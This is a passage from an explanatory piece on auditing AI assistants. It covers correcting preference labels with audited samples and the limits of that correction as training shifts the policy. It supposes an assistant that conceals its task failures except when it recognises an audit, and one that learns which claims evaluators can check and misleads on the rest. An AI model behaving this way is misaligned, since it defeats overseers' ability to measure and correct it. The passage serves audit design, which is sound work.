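The correction recovered most of the loss when the errors were random reversals, and about 60% of it when they came from the weak judge, whose errors were more like those of real raters. Random reversals pull every preference towards 50% without favouring any type of answer, whereas a system that conceals failures produces errors that all favour concealment.

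The cheap labels in this method don't have to come from an AI. A company could use the method to correct users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with a random sample of informed judgements. But Xia and colleagues' framework defines human labels as correct, so evaluators whom the system can mislead would pass their errors on to the corrected model. The theory also implies that keeping the audit's error constant requires the number of audited labels to grow in proportion to the rate of disagreement, so a system that misleads more users needs a larger audit.

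The correction also becomes less reliable as training changes the policy. The method weights each audited pair by how much more often the current policy would produce those two answers than it did when people judged them. If both answers have become ten times as common, the pair gets a weight of 100. If training produces a form of concealment that was absent from the audited answers, no weight can correct for it, and the company needs a new audit.

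### When a system can recognise an audit

All of these checks require that the system's behaviour not depend on whether an item is part of the audit. Suppose the assistant that fails 40% of its tasks conceals every failure except when it recognises an audit, and it recognises 90% of audited tasks. An audit of 400 tasks would find about 16 concealed failures, or 4% of tasks, when the real rate is 40%. A larger audit would narrow the uncertainty around 4% without correcting the error.

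For ordinary conversations, a company can meet the condition by choosing the sample after the conversations end, so that the system can't react to the choice during them. The company stores the conversations and the tool records where the system can't edit them, then draws random numbers to decide which conversations evaluators will see. It should also wait until conversations have ended to pick users for follow-up surveys.

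Impossible tasks and other staged tests can't work this way, because the company has to set them up in advance. Details of the setup could reveal the test to the system. Testers' accounts may be new, their requests may be unusually tidy, and a tool rigged to fail may differ slightly from the real one. The company can compare the system's behaviour in staged tests with its behaviour on similar real tasks, including how long its answers are, which tools it calls and how often it admits failure. A difference suggests that the system may be responding to the test. If the company finds no difference, the system could still be distinguishing the two in a way the company hasn't measured.

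A system can learn what evaluators are able to verify even when the audit sample is chosen afterwards. Suppose evaluators can check bookings but not advice about relationships, and the company trains on their judgements. Training will then discourage false claims about bookings but not misleading advice. The system treats audited and unaudited conversations identically, so the condition holds, but good audit results are little evidence that the advice is sound. Keeping some audited conversations out of training and changing what evaluators check each round would make this easier to notice.
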